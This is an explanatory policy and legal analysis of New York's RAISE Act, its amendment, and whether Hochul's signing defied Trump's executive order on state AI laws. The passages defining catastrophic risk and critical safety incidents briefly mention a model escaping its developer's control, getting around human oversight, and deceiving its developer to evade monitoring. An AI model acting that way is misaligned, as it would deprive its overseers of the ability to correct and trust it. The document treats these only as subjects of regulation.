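# Did Governor Hochul's signing of New York's RAISE Act defy President Trump's executive order on state AI laws?

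## What did Trump order, and what did Hochul sign?

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. On 19 December, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Much of the coverage described her as defying Trump. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* referred to "Hochul's defiant signing", and *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, by two lawyers at a New York firm (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), called it "an ostensible act of defiance". Whether she defied him depends on whom his order applied to and what it required them to do.

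### The executive order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds the officials who answer to him, within the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given them. State governors do not answer to him, and he cannot repeal a state law or an act of Congress by signing an order.

Trump's order is Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, he complained that state AI laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some force "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some reach beyond the state's own borders. The only example he named was a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to publish a list of "onerous"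 ones and deny certain broadband money to states whose laws were on it. He also told other agencies to review their own grants, two federal regulators to examine whether federal rules could displace state ones, and two presidential advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

All of these instructions go to federal officials. The order does not direct governors to veto bills or legislatures to stop passing them, and it does not mention New York. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), says the order "seeks to establish federal supremacy over state AI regulation". That is a fair account of the order's aim, as long as "seeks to establish" is not read as "establishes".

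Trump was seeking what lawyers call preemption. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law outranks state law, and where the two conflict, a court will refuse to apply the state law. Congress can state in a statute that it preempts state law, or a court can infer preemption, for instance where a company could not obey both laws. Regulations that an agency issues under authority from Congress can also preempt state law. If Congress gave AI companies fifteen days to report accidents and barred the states from setting any other deadline, a state law demanding a report in three days would be preempted. Preemption requires a federal law of some kind, and a president's statement of policy does not qualify.

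Congress had not passed such a law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from that year's budget bill. Supporters tried again in the autumn through the annual defence bill, which often includes unrelated measures because Congress passes one every year. That attempt failed in early December, days before Trump signed his order.

The order reads as a stopgap. Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a single national standard, and that "until such a national standard exists" it would act against the most onerous state laws. He told his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state laws in conflict with his policy, but spare otherwise lawful ones on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own purchase and use of AI. He would not have needed to ask Congress to preempt those conflicting laws if the order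 had already done so.

### The RAISE Act as it will apply

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in a version quite different from the one Hochul signed in December 2025. The changes come from a chapter amendment, which in New York is a second statute that revises a newly signed law under a deal between the governor and the legislature. Hochul signed that amendment (S8828 in the state Senate, A9449 in the Assembly) on 27 March 2026, according to the action log in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Summaries from December 2025 are unreliable on the details because they tend to mix the two texts. Berman and Oberfield, for example, gave the penalties from the agreed amendment alongside the start date from the original bill. The figures that follow come from the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

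The RAISE Act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model". That is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act applies to models that operate in New York "in whole or in part", so a developer based in California is covered if its model has users in Manhattan. Universities in the state are exempt for their academic research.

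The act addresses what legislators called catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

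Large developers must write and publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce these risks, and then they must follow it. The framework has to cover, among other things:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities would count as dangerous, and the safeguards that then apply
- the use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model
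- risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

Large frontier developers must review their framework every year and publish any material change within thirty days, with a justification. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Smaller frontier developers only have to provide a short notice with details such as the model's intended uses and languages. No frontier developer, large or small, may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

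A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

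The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, which can make rules. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their major owners, share its running costs and, every three months by default, send it a summary of the risks they have assessed from internal use of their models. The office had hired one full-time employee by September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Registration opened that autumn, and on 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

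James can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to file a report, making a false statement and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not face these penalties. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

The RAISE Act allows for a federal incident-reporting standard, although none existed when legislators wrote the provision. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets standards at least as strict as New York's, the office may designate it. A developer can then meet its New York duty by meeting the federal one and sending copies to the state.

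### The text that Hochul signed in December

On 19 December 2025 Hochul signed the bill that the legislature had passed on 12 June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). In her approval memorandum she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and recorded an agreement with the legislature to change it. Under this arrangement, which is common in Albany, the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the changes she asked for, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains.

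The amendment repeals the whole article that the June bill had added to New York's business law and replaces it with a new one. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White, and it passed its second chamber on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a simple count from 19 December was 19 March. Read literally, the stricter June text was therefore in force for about a week.

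The rewrite was modeled on SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

| | RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for a large developer | over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | over $500 million annual revenue | over $500 million annual revenue |
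| Casualties that define the gravest harm | 100 or more | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | yes | no | no |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Reports go to | attorney general and homeland security division | new office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
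| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The third row matters most. Under the June text, a large developer could not release a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this prohibition first among the differences between that bill and California's. The amended act drops the prohibition. It requires a developer to publish its safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it, but no clause forbids releasing a model because it is dangerous.

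The list of reportable incidents also shrank, though the 72-hour reporting deadline stayed. Under the June text, a theft of model weights was reportable whenever it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. Other changes made the law stricter. They lowered the casualty threshold from a hundred people to just over fifty and added a registration duty and regular summaries on internal use.

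Berman and Oberfield judged that New York's law "does not advance substantively further" than California's SB 53. That is about right for the core duties. The computing and revenue thresholds match, as do the main terms of the definition of catastrophic risk, and a company that has written a framework for California has done most of the work needed for New York. But their judgment is too strong for reporting and supervision. New York's three-day reporting deadline is much tighter than California's fifteen days. New York also has an office funded by developers' fees with the power to write further rules, which the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, pointed to in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). He also claimed that New York requires more detailed safety plans, and the wording modestly supports this. California requires a developer to describe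 how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's act, however, lacks California's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies.

The RAISE Act that Hochul signed is separate from the "RAISE Act 2.0," which was proposed in November 2026. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026) describes that proposal, which would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limits on computing power.

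## Was the signing intended as defiance?

### How the press described it

eWeek and Berman and Oberfield called the signing defiant, and several other outlets made much the same point in different words. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives, described it as "a shot across the bow" at Trump's order. The writer of Gizmodo's *New York State Just Put Itself on a Legal Collision Course* guessed at a motive, suggesting that New York partly meant the act to "troll" Silicon Valley Republicans such as the investor Marc Andreessen. A week before the signing, Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025) had already presented the story as a contest between the two politicians.

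None of these articles quoted Hochul or an aide saying that she signed because of the order. The writers inferred defiance from the dates. eWeek also wrongly reported that the order explicitly criticises California's similar law, when Trump named only Colorado's.

Other outlets only noted the timing. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* mentioned that the signing came a week after the order. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden wrote in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that it came "just eight days after". The summary of a Wall Street Journal story by Bousquette, *The RAISE Act requires AI companies with $500M+ in revenue to publish*, placed it "days after President Trump moved to block states from regulating AI". Bloomberg Government's headline, *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), named the tech industry,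 rather than Trump, as the bill's opponent.

On 15 December, four days before the signing, however, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) predicted that some state officials might shelve or modify AI bills in light of the order. It suggested that Hochul's handling of the RAISE Act might already be an example.

### What Hochul, the sponsors and the White House said

Hochul criticised the federal government but did not name Trump. In the press release that Axios quoted, she said that New York and California were creating a "unified benchmark" while the federal government "lags behind". City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* quotes her sharper post on X: "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI ..."

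Her approval memorandum was drier. In a long passage reprinted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul listed the changes she had negotiated and wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement". She did not mention the federal government in that passage.

Saying that the federal government "lags behind" is a complaint that it has done too little, which is different from objecting to Trump's attempt to stop the states. Hochul's office had been making this complaint for some time. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, used the phrase "in the absence of federal leadership" in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), an article of 11 December that still described the executive order as a plan. Even Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC,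 began her case for changing the bill with "In the absence of congressional action".

Gavin Newsom, by contrast, responded to the order by accusing Trump of "running a con", according to Beecher Local's *Hochul weighs AI regulations as Trump sets federal rules* (2025). The same article quoted Hochul only on two other bills she had signed that day, which covered AI-generated performers in advertising and the use of dead people's likenesses.

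Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, did present the signing as a victory over Trump. "We defeated Trump's – and his donors – attempt to stop RAISE through executive action," he said in a statement that Axios took from Hochul's press release. This is the best evidence for defiance on the governor's side, because her office chose to publish it. But Bores had his own reasons for saying it, since he was running for Congress in Manhattan and a group backed by technology money was running advertisements against him.

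Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, attacked Trump on the day of the order, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's signature. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes* (2025), he called the order "autocratic", said Trump was "bought and sold by Big Tech" and urged New York to "fight harder than ever". When Hochul signed the bill, its two sponsors issued their own release through the New York State Senate. They blamed technology lobbyists and venture capitalists for trying to kill the bill and did not mention Trump.

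Axios, City & State, CIO Dive and Gizmodo reported no White House response to the signing. The closest thing to one was a remark eight days earlier, on 11 December, by David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Beecher Local reported him saying that states had already passed over a hundred AI laws, a quarter of them in California, New York and Illinois. He was complaining about the number of state laws, and the RAISE Act was not yet one of them.

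### The timetable

Both houses had passed the bill on 12 June 2025, six months before Trump signed his order. The legislature delivered it to Hochul on Tuesday 9 December, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). Such long gaps are common in New York because the governor's time limit starts only when she asks for a bill, as Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul therefore started the time limit herself, two days before the order. But she knew an order was likely, because Trump had said that week that he would sign one to create "One Rulebook" for AI, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

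Reporters disagreed about Hochul's deadline. Axios gave the limit as ten days, not counting Sundays. Counted from 9 December, that ends on Saturday 20 December, the date Lapowsky also gave. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) gave 19 December, which matches the same count from Monday 8 December, the day it reported that she called for the bill. MultiState wrote that she had until the end of the year. So did Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, who treated 19 December as the deadline for negotiations only.

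These dates are mostly consistent. The end of the year was probably the deadline for a bill the governor had not yet requested, and the ten-day limit applied once she requested it. If so, her deadline was 20 December, and she signed the bill a day earlier. She could have delayed the decision by requesting the bill later in December, but she had already requested it when Trump signed his order.

It is less clear what would have happened if Hochul had done nothing. Andrews wrote that the bill would have died at the end of the year by pocket veto, New York's rule that an unsigned bill dies once the legislature has adjourned for good. While the legislature is formally in session, a bill that the governor leaves unsigned for ten days becomes law. If the ten-day limit applied, as most of the reporting suggests, inaction would have given New York the June text, including its ban on releasing unreasonably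 risky models, without any agreement to soften it. Doing nothing could then have produced a law much further from what Trump wanted than the one she signed.

If Hochul had vetoed the bill, its sponsors would have had to start again in 2026 unless two-thirds of each house voted to override her. Route Fifty's sources thought a veto likely if she refused to compromise, and she vetoed a health data privacy bill in the same period, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*.

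### The bargaining

Technology companies and investors had been trying to influence the bill for months. The American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky. It also sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill, Dayen reported. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began running advertisements against Bores in the week that Hochul requested the bill. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and this one's funders include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

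Both sides also raised money for Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, held fundraisers for her, according to Dayen. Bores held one that brought in $250,000, according to Lapowsky. Dayen's sources suspected that she had delayed acting on the bill to collect donations from both sides. Devoe denied that donations affected the governor's decisions.

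On 9 December Hochul sent legislators her proposed changes, which replaced the entire bill with language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. Her version removed the release ban, extended the reporting deadline from 72 hours to fifteen days, and lowered the maximum fine to $1 million. It also dropped a provision on "knowledge distillation", the use of a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, which the sponsors had included to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. One of Lapowsky's sources described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it". Another saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill, since the largest developers already had to obey the same rules in California.

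The industry argued that copying California's law would spare companies a second set of rules. If New York adopted the same framework, Samuels told Route Fifty, "then we've just created a national standard". Bores and Gounardes regarded California's law as a minimum and had set out to pass something stronger. After Trump signed his order, Route Fifty reported that the two sides were still at a stalemate.

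They reached a deal the following week. The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline and a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened, but not the release ban, the distillation provision or the test based on computing costs, which would have caught developers with powerful models and little revenue. Fines for repeat violations went up to $3 million, although Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to DWT. "We have passed now the strongest law in the country," Gounardes told City & State.

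Much of the industry was content too. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told The New York Times that the two states together were "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a federal standard. Anthropic also supported the law. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network welcomed Hochul's amendments but worried that the act still added to a "growing patchwork" of state rules.

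### Did the order change her decision?

DLA Piper's suggestion that Hochul softened the bill because of the order does not fit the dates well. She proposed her rewrite on 9 December, and Trump signed the order on the 11th. She could have been reacting to his earlier announcement, but a simpler explanation is that the rewrite gave the industry what it had long been asking for, and that Hochul often signs bills on condition that legislators amend them. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) attributed her year-end decisions to a "long practice of walking a narrow line" between progressive groups and business.

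After Trump signed the order, Hochul moved closer to the legislators' position. Between 11 and 19 December, she agreed to restore the 72-hour deadline, the higher fines and the more detailed safety plans. A governor who feared the order would more likely have held to her first offer or vetoed the bill. Hochul accepted a stricter law than she had proposed, knowing that Trump had threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. This is the best argument for calling the signing defiant, and it is stronger than the argument from timing that most of the press relied on.

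It still does not show that she signed the bill to defy him. She had requested the bill and opened negotiations before Trump issued his order, and she made concessions the sponsors had been demanding anyway. The result also addressed part of Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since the two states' rules are now much closer than they would have been under the June text. Dayen argued at the time that her rewrite could make efforts like Trump's "obsolete", because the industry would get light and fairly uniform rules without federal help.

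Hochul would probably have signed a similar deal if Trump had never issued the order. She used the order to criticise Washington, but she didn't give it as a reason for signing in anything she said or wrote about the decision.

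## What could the order do to New York, and what has it done?

Hochul exposed New York to the measures in Trump's order by signing the RAISE Act, whatever her reasons were. The order, as published in the Federal Register, contains seven instructions that could affect the state, all addressed to federal officials.

| Section | Who must act | Deadline | Depends on the Commerce evaluation? | Possible cost to New York |
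|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | attorney general | 10 January 2026 | no | a court order blocking the RAISE Act |
| 4 | commerce secretary | 11 March 2026 | (this is the evaluation) | none directly |
| 5(a) | commerce secretary | 11 March 2026 | yes | leftover broadband money |
| 5(b) | all federal agencies | none | no | other discretionary grants |
| 6 | chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the evaluation | yes | a federal reporting rule in place of New York's |
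| 7 | chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 | no | probably none |
| 8 | two presidential advisers | none | no | none unless Congress passes a law |

Each possible cost in the last column requires a further decision by an agency, a court or Congress.

### The tools

Lawsuits are the most direct threat. Section 3 required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. Trump suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. He also allowed challenges to any law that is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", which LawAI, a legal think tank, read as covering any other legal basis "that DOJ can come up with". But the attorney general's judgment does not bind a court, so the task force would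 have to persuade a federal judge, and New York could enforce the act until a judge ordered it to stop.

The Commerce evaluation in section 4 is a published list of "onerous" state laws and has no legal force of its own. At a minimum, it must cover laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, such as its protection of free speech. The RAISE Act is largely a disclosure law and does not regulate what a model tells its users, so the second category is the more likely reason for listing it.

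The broadband penalty in section 5(a) applies only to states with laws on the list, and the deadline in section 6 runs from the list's publication. The task force can sue over any state AI law without waiting for the list.

Section 5(b) is broader and vaguer. Agencies had to review their discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who gets the money, and decide whether they could attach a condition on AI laws. To qualify, a state would need to have no conflicting law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce any such law while the grant lasted. New York could then keep the RAISE Act on the books and still qualify by agreeing not to enforce it. Trump named no grants or sums, so it is hard to estimate how much money New York could lose.

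The executive order requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, a subject close to that of the RAISE Act. It also requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs, but the RAISE Act requires no such changes. It is doubtful that either commission could displace a state law.

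The exceptions in Section 8, such as the one for child safety, limit only the bill that Trump's advisers were to propose to Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the commerce secretary from listing one. The White House has said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but the order's text does not hold officials to that promise. The RAISE Act would gain little from the exceptions anyway, since it fits none of the subjects they name.

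### New York's broadband money

The only penalty with a figure concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the programme.

New York's allocation is $664.6 million. Its building plan will use $287.2 million, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal New York Overview* (2026), which leaves $377.4 million. On the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, seventeen Democrats in the New York congressional delegation (2025) gave a lower figure for the remainder, "at least $273.52 million", in a letter to the Commerce Department. They probably relied on an earlier, more expensive building plan. Mary Scott Nabers' *Broadband grants target underserved New York communities* put the proposed awards at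 about $391 million, which would leave roughly the delegation's figure.

Section 5(a) covers only "non-deployment" funds, the money left after broadband construction, so it does not put the construction money at risk. New York has begun to carry out its construction plan, according to Telecompetitor's *New York details its $542M broadband plan, including $287M in BEAD awards*.

The leftover money was in doubt before Trump signed his order. States had planned to spend it on things like digital literacy classes and help with internet bills, but in June 2025 NTIA withdrew its approval for all such uses and promised new guidance. The delegation complained about that decision in its letter and did not mention AI.

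For New York to lose this money because of the RAISE Act, all of the following would have to happen:

1. The Commerce Department publishes its list.
2. The list includes the RAISE Act.
3. NTIA allows states to use leftover money for purposes other than construction, but excludes states on the list. If it allowed no state to do so, New York would lose the money with or without an AI law.
4. New York still has money left after a further round of building that NTIA announced in September 2026.
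5. NTIA refuses to pay New York, and its refusal survives any challenge in court.

The further round could shrink the sum considerably. About $21 billion remains nationally. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could take $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion of that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). If it took the same share in New York, the state would have roughly $210 million to $275 million left to lose. The actual amount depends on how many homes and businesses in New York qualify.

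The last step raises the question of what conditions the federal government can attach to a grant. Trump acknowledged limits when he wrote that states on the list should be ineligible "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. It also held that such conditions must be clear to states when they accept the money and must relate to the purpose of the grant. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the court stopped Congress from threatening states' existing Medicaid money to make them expand that health programme, because the threat left them no real choice.

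New York would struggle to show that it had no real choice, since $377 million is well under 1 per cent of its annual budget. It would have a better case that Congress never approved the condition, because an agency can add only conditions that Congress has authorised it to add. In both of those disputes Congress had written the condition into a statute, but the 2021 broadband law does not mention state AI laws. New York could also argue that AI safety reports have little to do with rural internet access. Trump seems to have expected this objection, because he told NTIA to explain in its notice how fragmented AI regulation threatens the broadband programme.

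In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that NTIA should have submitted its June changes to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. The law firm Cooley, in *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule* (2025), treated the AI condition as adding to the resulting legal risk. A notice that excluded states because of their AI laws might also have to go to Congress.

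### Missed deadlines and a list that did not appear

The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote in June for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that the department was the only agency to act on time.

While the Commerce Department was preparing its list, two House Republicans, Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to include the RAISE Act, Colorado's AI law and a New York City ordinance on hiring software. In their letter of 19 February (Evans 2026), they objected that the RAISE Act imposed "mandatory annual audits" and would make New York "a de facto national regulator". The amended act, which legislators had introduced six weeks earlier, requires only a yearly self-review, so the first objection does not apply to it. The two congressmen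 did not mention that a listing could cost New York several hundred million dollars in broadband money.

Lutnick's department did not publish the list on 11 March. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that five days before the deadline, the head of NTIA, Arielle Roth, had postponed the broadband notice, saying the agency needed more time to review comments. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that the list, the broadband notice and the FTC's statement were all overdue. The advisers had released their proposal to Congress in March, as a four-page set of priorities. Axios also described the White House calling legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed. The order does not mention this method, which would be less useful in Albany.

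Some websites wrongly reported that the Commerce Department had met its deadline. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gave a publication date of 11 March and named Colorado's AI law and California's SB 53 among the laws on the list. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) also described a report released that day. But Axios reported in April that the evaluation had not been published, and Jung wrote on 22 June that the department had "yet to publish" it.

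Next, in the summer, the FTC proposed a policy statement and invited comments until 31 July. It named Colorado's law as one that appears to make companies alter their models' output. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, linked the proposal directly to section 7 of Trump's order and noted that Colorado had since revised the law.

On 3 September NTIA issued a notice on the leftover broadband money, but it covered only another round of building. NTIA left other uses to "subsequent guidance", Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported. That guidance will also have to specify which states lose access because of "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. A spokesperson said NTIA first wanted a better idea of what the building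 round would cost. That round could take up to 277 days, until June 2027, five months after the RAISE Act takes effect.

Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting for the guidance at the end of September, when six senators from both parties pressed Lutnick and Roth for it. The Commerce Department appears to have neither published its list nor imposed the broadband penalty by early December. Without the list, the FCC's 90 days have not started. Companies that want New York on the list cannot use the order to force the department to publish it, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

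### The lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department has been more active, but against other states. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, which Trump had criticised in his order. The law covered AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions, and required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". On 24 April the department asked to join the case on xAI's side.

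The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected groups such as races and sexes, yet exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument would be of little use against the RAISE Act, which deals with catastrophic risk and has no rules on discrimination.

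Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked enforcement three days later, according to WLF. Jung called this the task force's first win. It was a win in practice, but because the state had already agreed to the pause, the court's order is weak evidence that the constitutional argument was sound. Colorado lawmakers then moved to replace the law with a narrower one, and by mid-July Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the original had been repealed. The repeal gave xAI and the department what they wanted from the case.

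The federal government deserves only part of the credit, because the law was already in trouble when the lawsuit added pressure. Governor Jared Polis had signed it in 2024 with reservations and later called for Congress to override state AI laws, as Evans and Langworthy pointed out in their letter. He had also called a special session to amend the law, and legislators had postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Hochul, by contrast, had negotiated the RAISE Act's final terms herself.

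In June, seven weeks after the department entered the Colorado case, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given "no indication" of carrying out its threat to go to court against a state's AI law or withhold money. That is consistent with the department's role in Colorado if "going to court" means starting a lawsuit, because xAI sued the state and the department joined later. The department's press release also quoted the heads of two other divisions and did not mention the task force or the executive order. Still, a reader of the article could easily and wrongly conclude that the department had stayed out of court altogether. The report was right about the threat to withhold money.

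The department acted more cautiously in Minnesota, where xAI sued the state in July over a ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. On 18 August the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party to the case. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

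As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have sued New York or joined a suit against it. xAI sued Colorado less than twelve weeks before that state's law was due to take effect, and the RAISE Act reached the same point in October. The department could still sue at any time, but Jung expects it to have more difficulty in cases it brings alone, and it may not easily find a company to lead a suit against New York. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act. xAI, which sued Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws, is a more plausible candidate.

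A second Justice Department task force, announced in November, has a different job, which is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### New York's preparations

Trump's order does not seem to have discouraged other states much. A policy director told the Associated Press that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored a bill that Illinois legislators passed, told the news agency, "we're pretty independent." Her bill drew on New York's and California's laws and added independent audits.

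New York has gone ahead with registering large developers and setting up the attorney general's enforcement unit. The attorney general's office would also defend the RAISE Act if the Justice Department sued.

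## Does any federal law override the RAISE Act?

No federal law overrode the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and none does as of early December 2026. Congress has not passed a statute on the safety of frontier models, and no federal agency has issued binding rules on how developers assess or report catastrophic risks. A court could still find all or part of the act unconstitutional, and Congress could pass a law that overrides it.

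### Preemption

Preemption requires a valid federal law, and it takes three forms. In express preemption, Congress explicitly bars states from regulating a subject. In field preemption, federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that judges infer Congress left no room for state rules, as with radiation safety at nuclear plants. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

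Two Supreme Court cases about pigs in California show how much a state's power to regulate depends on the laws Congress has passed. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the court struck down state rules on the slaughter of pigs that could not walk, because the Federal Meat Inspection Act barred states from adding to federal slaughterhouse rules. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in cramped pens, which Congress had not regulated.

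New York is in the position that California was in over the pens. No federal statute expressly preempts state safety rules for frontier models. Congress has not occupied the field either, since its AI statutes mostly fund research or address particular harms, such as intimate images published without consent. The law firm Ropes & Gray thought the order pointed most naturally to conflict preemption, on the theory that state laws obstruct federal objectives. But those objectives have to come from Congress, and the order's "minimally burdensome" policy comes from Trump. Ropes & Gray also noted that Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws. Judges usually give failed bills little weight, but these do not help a challenger.

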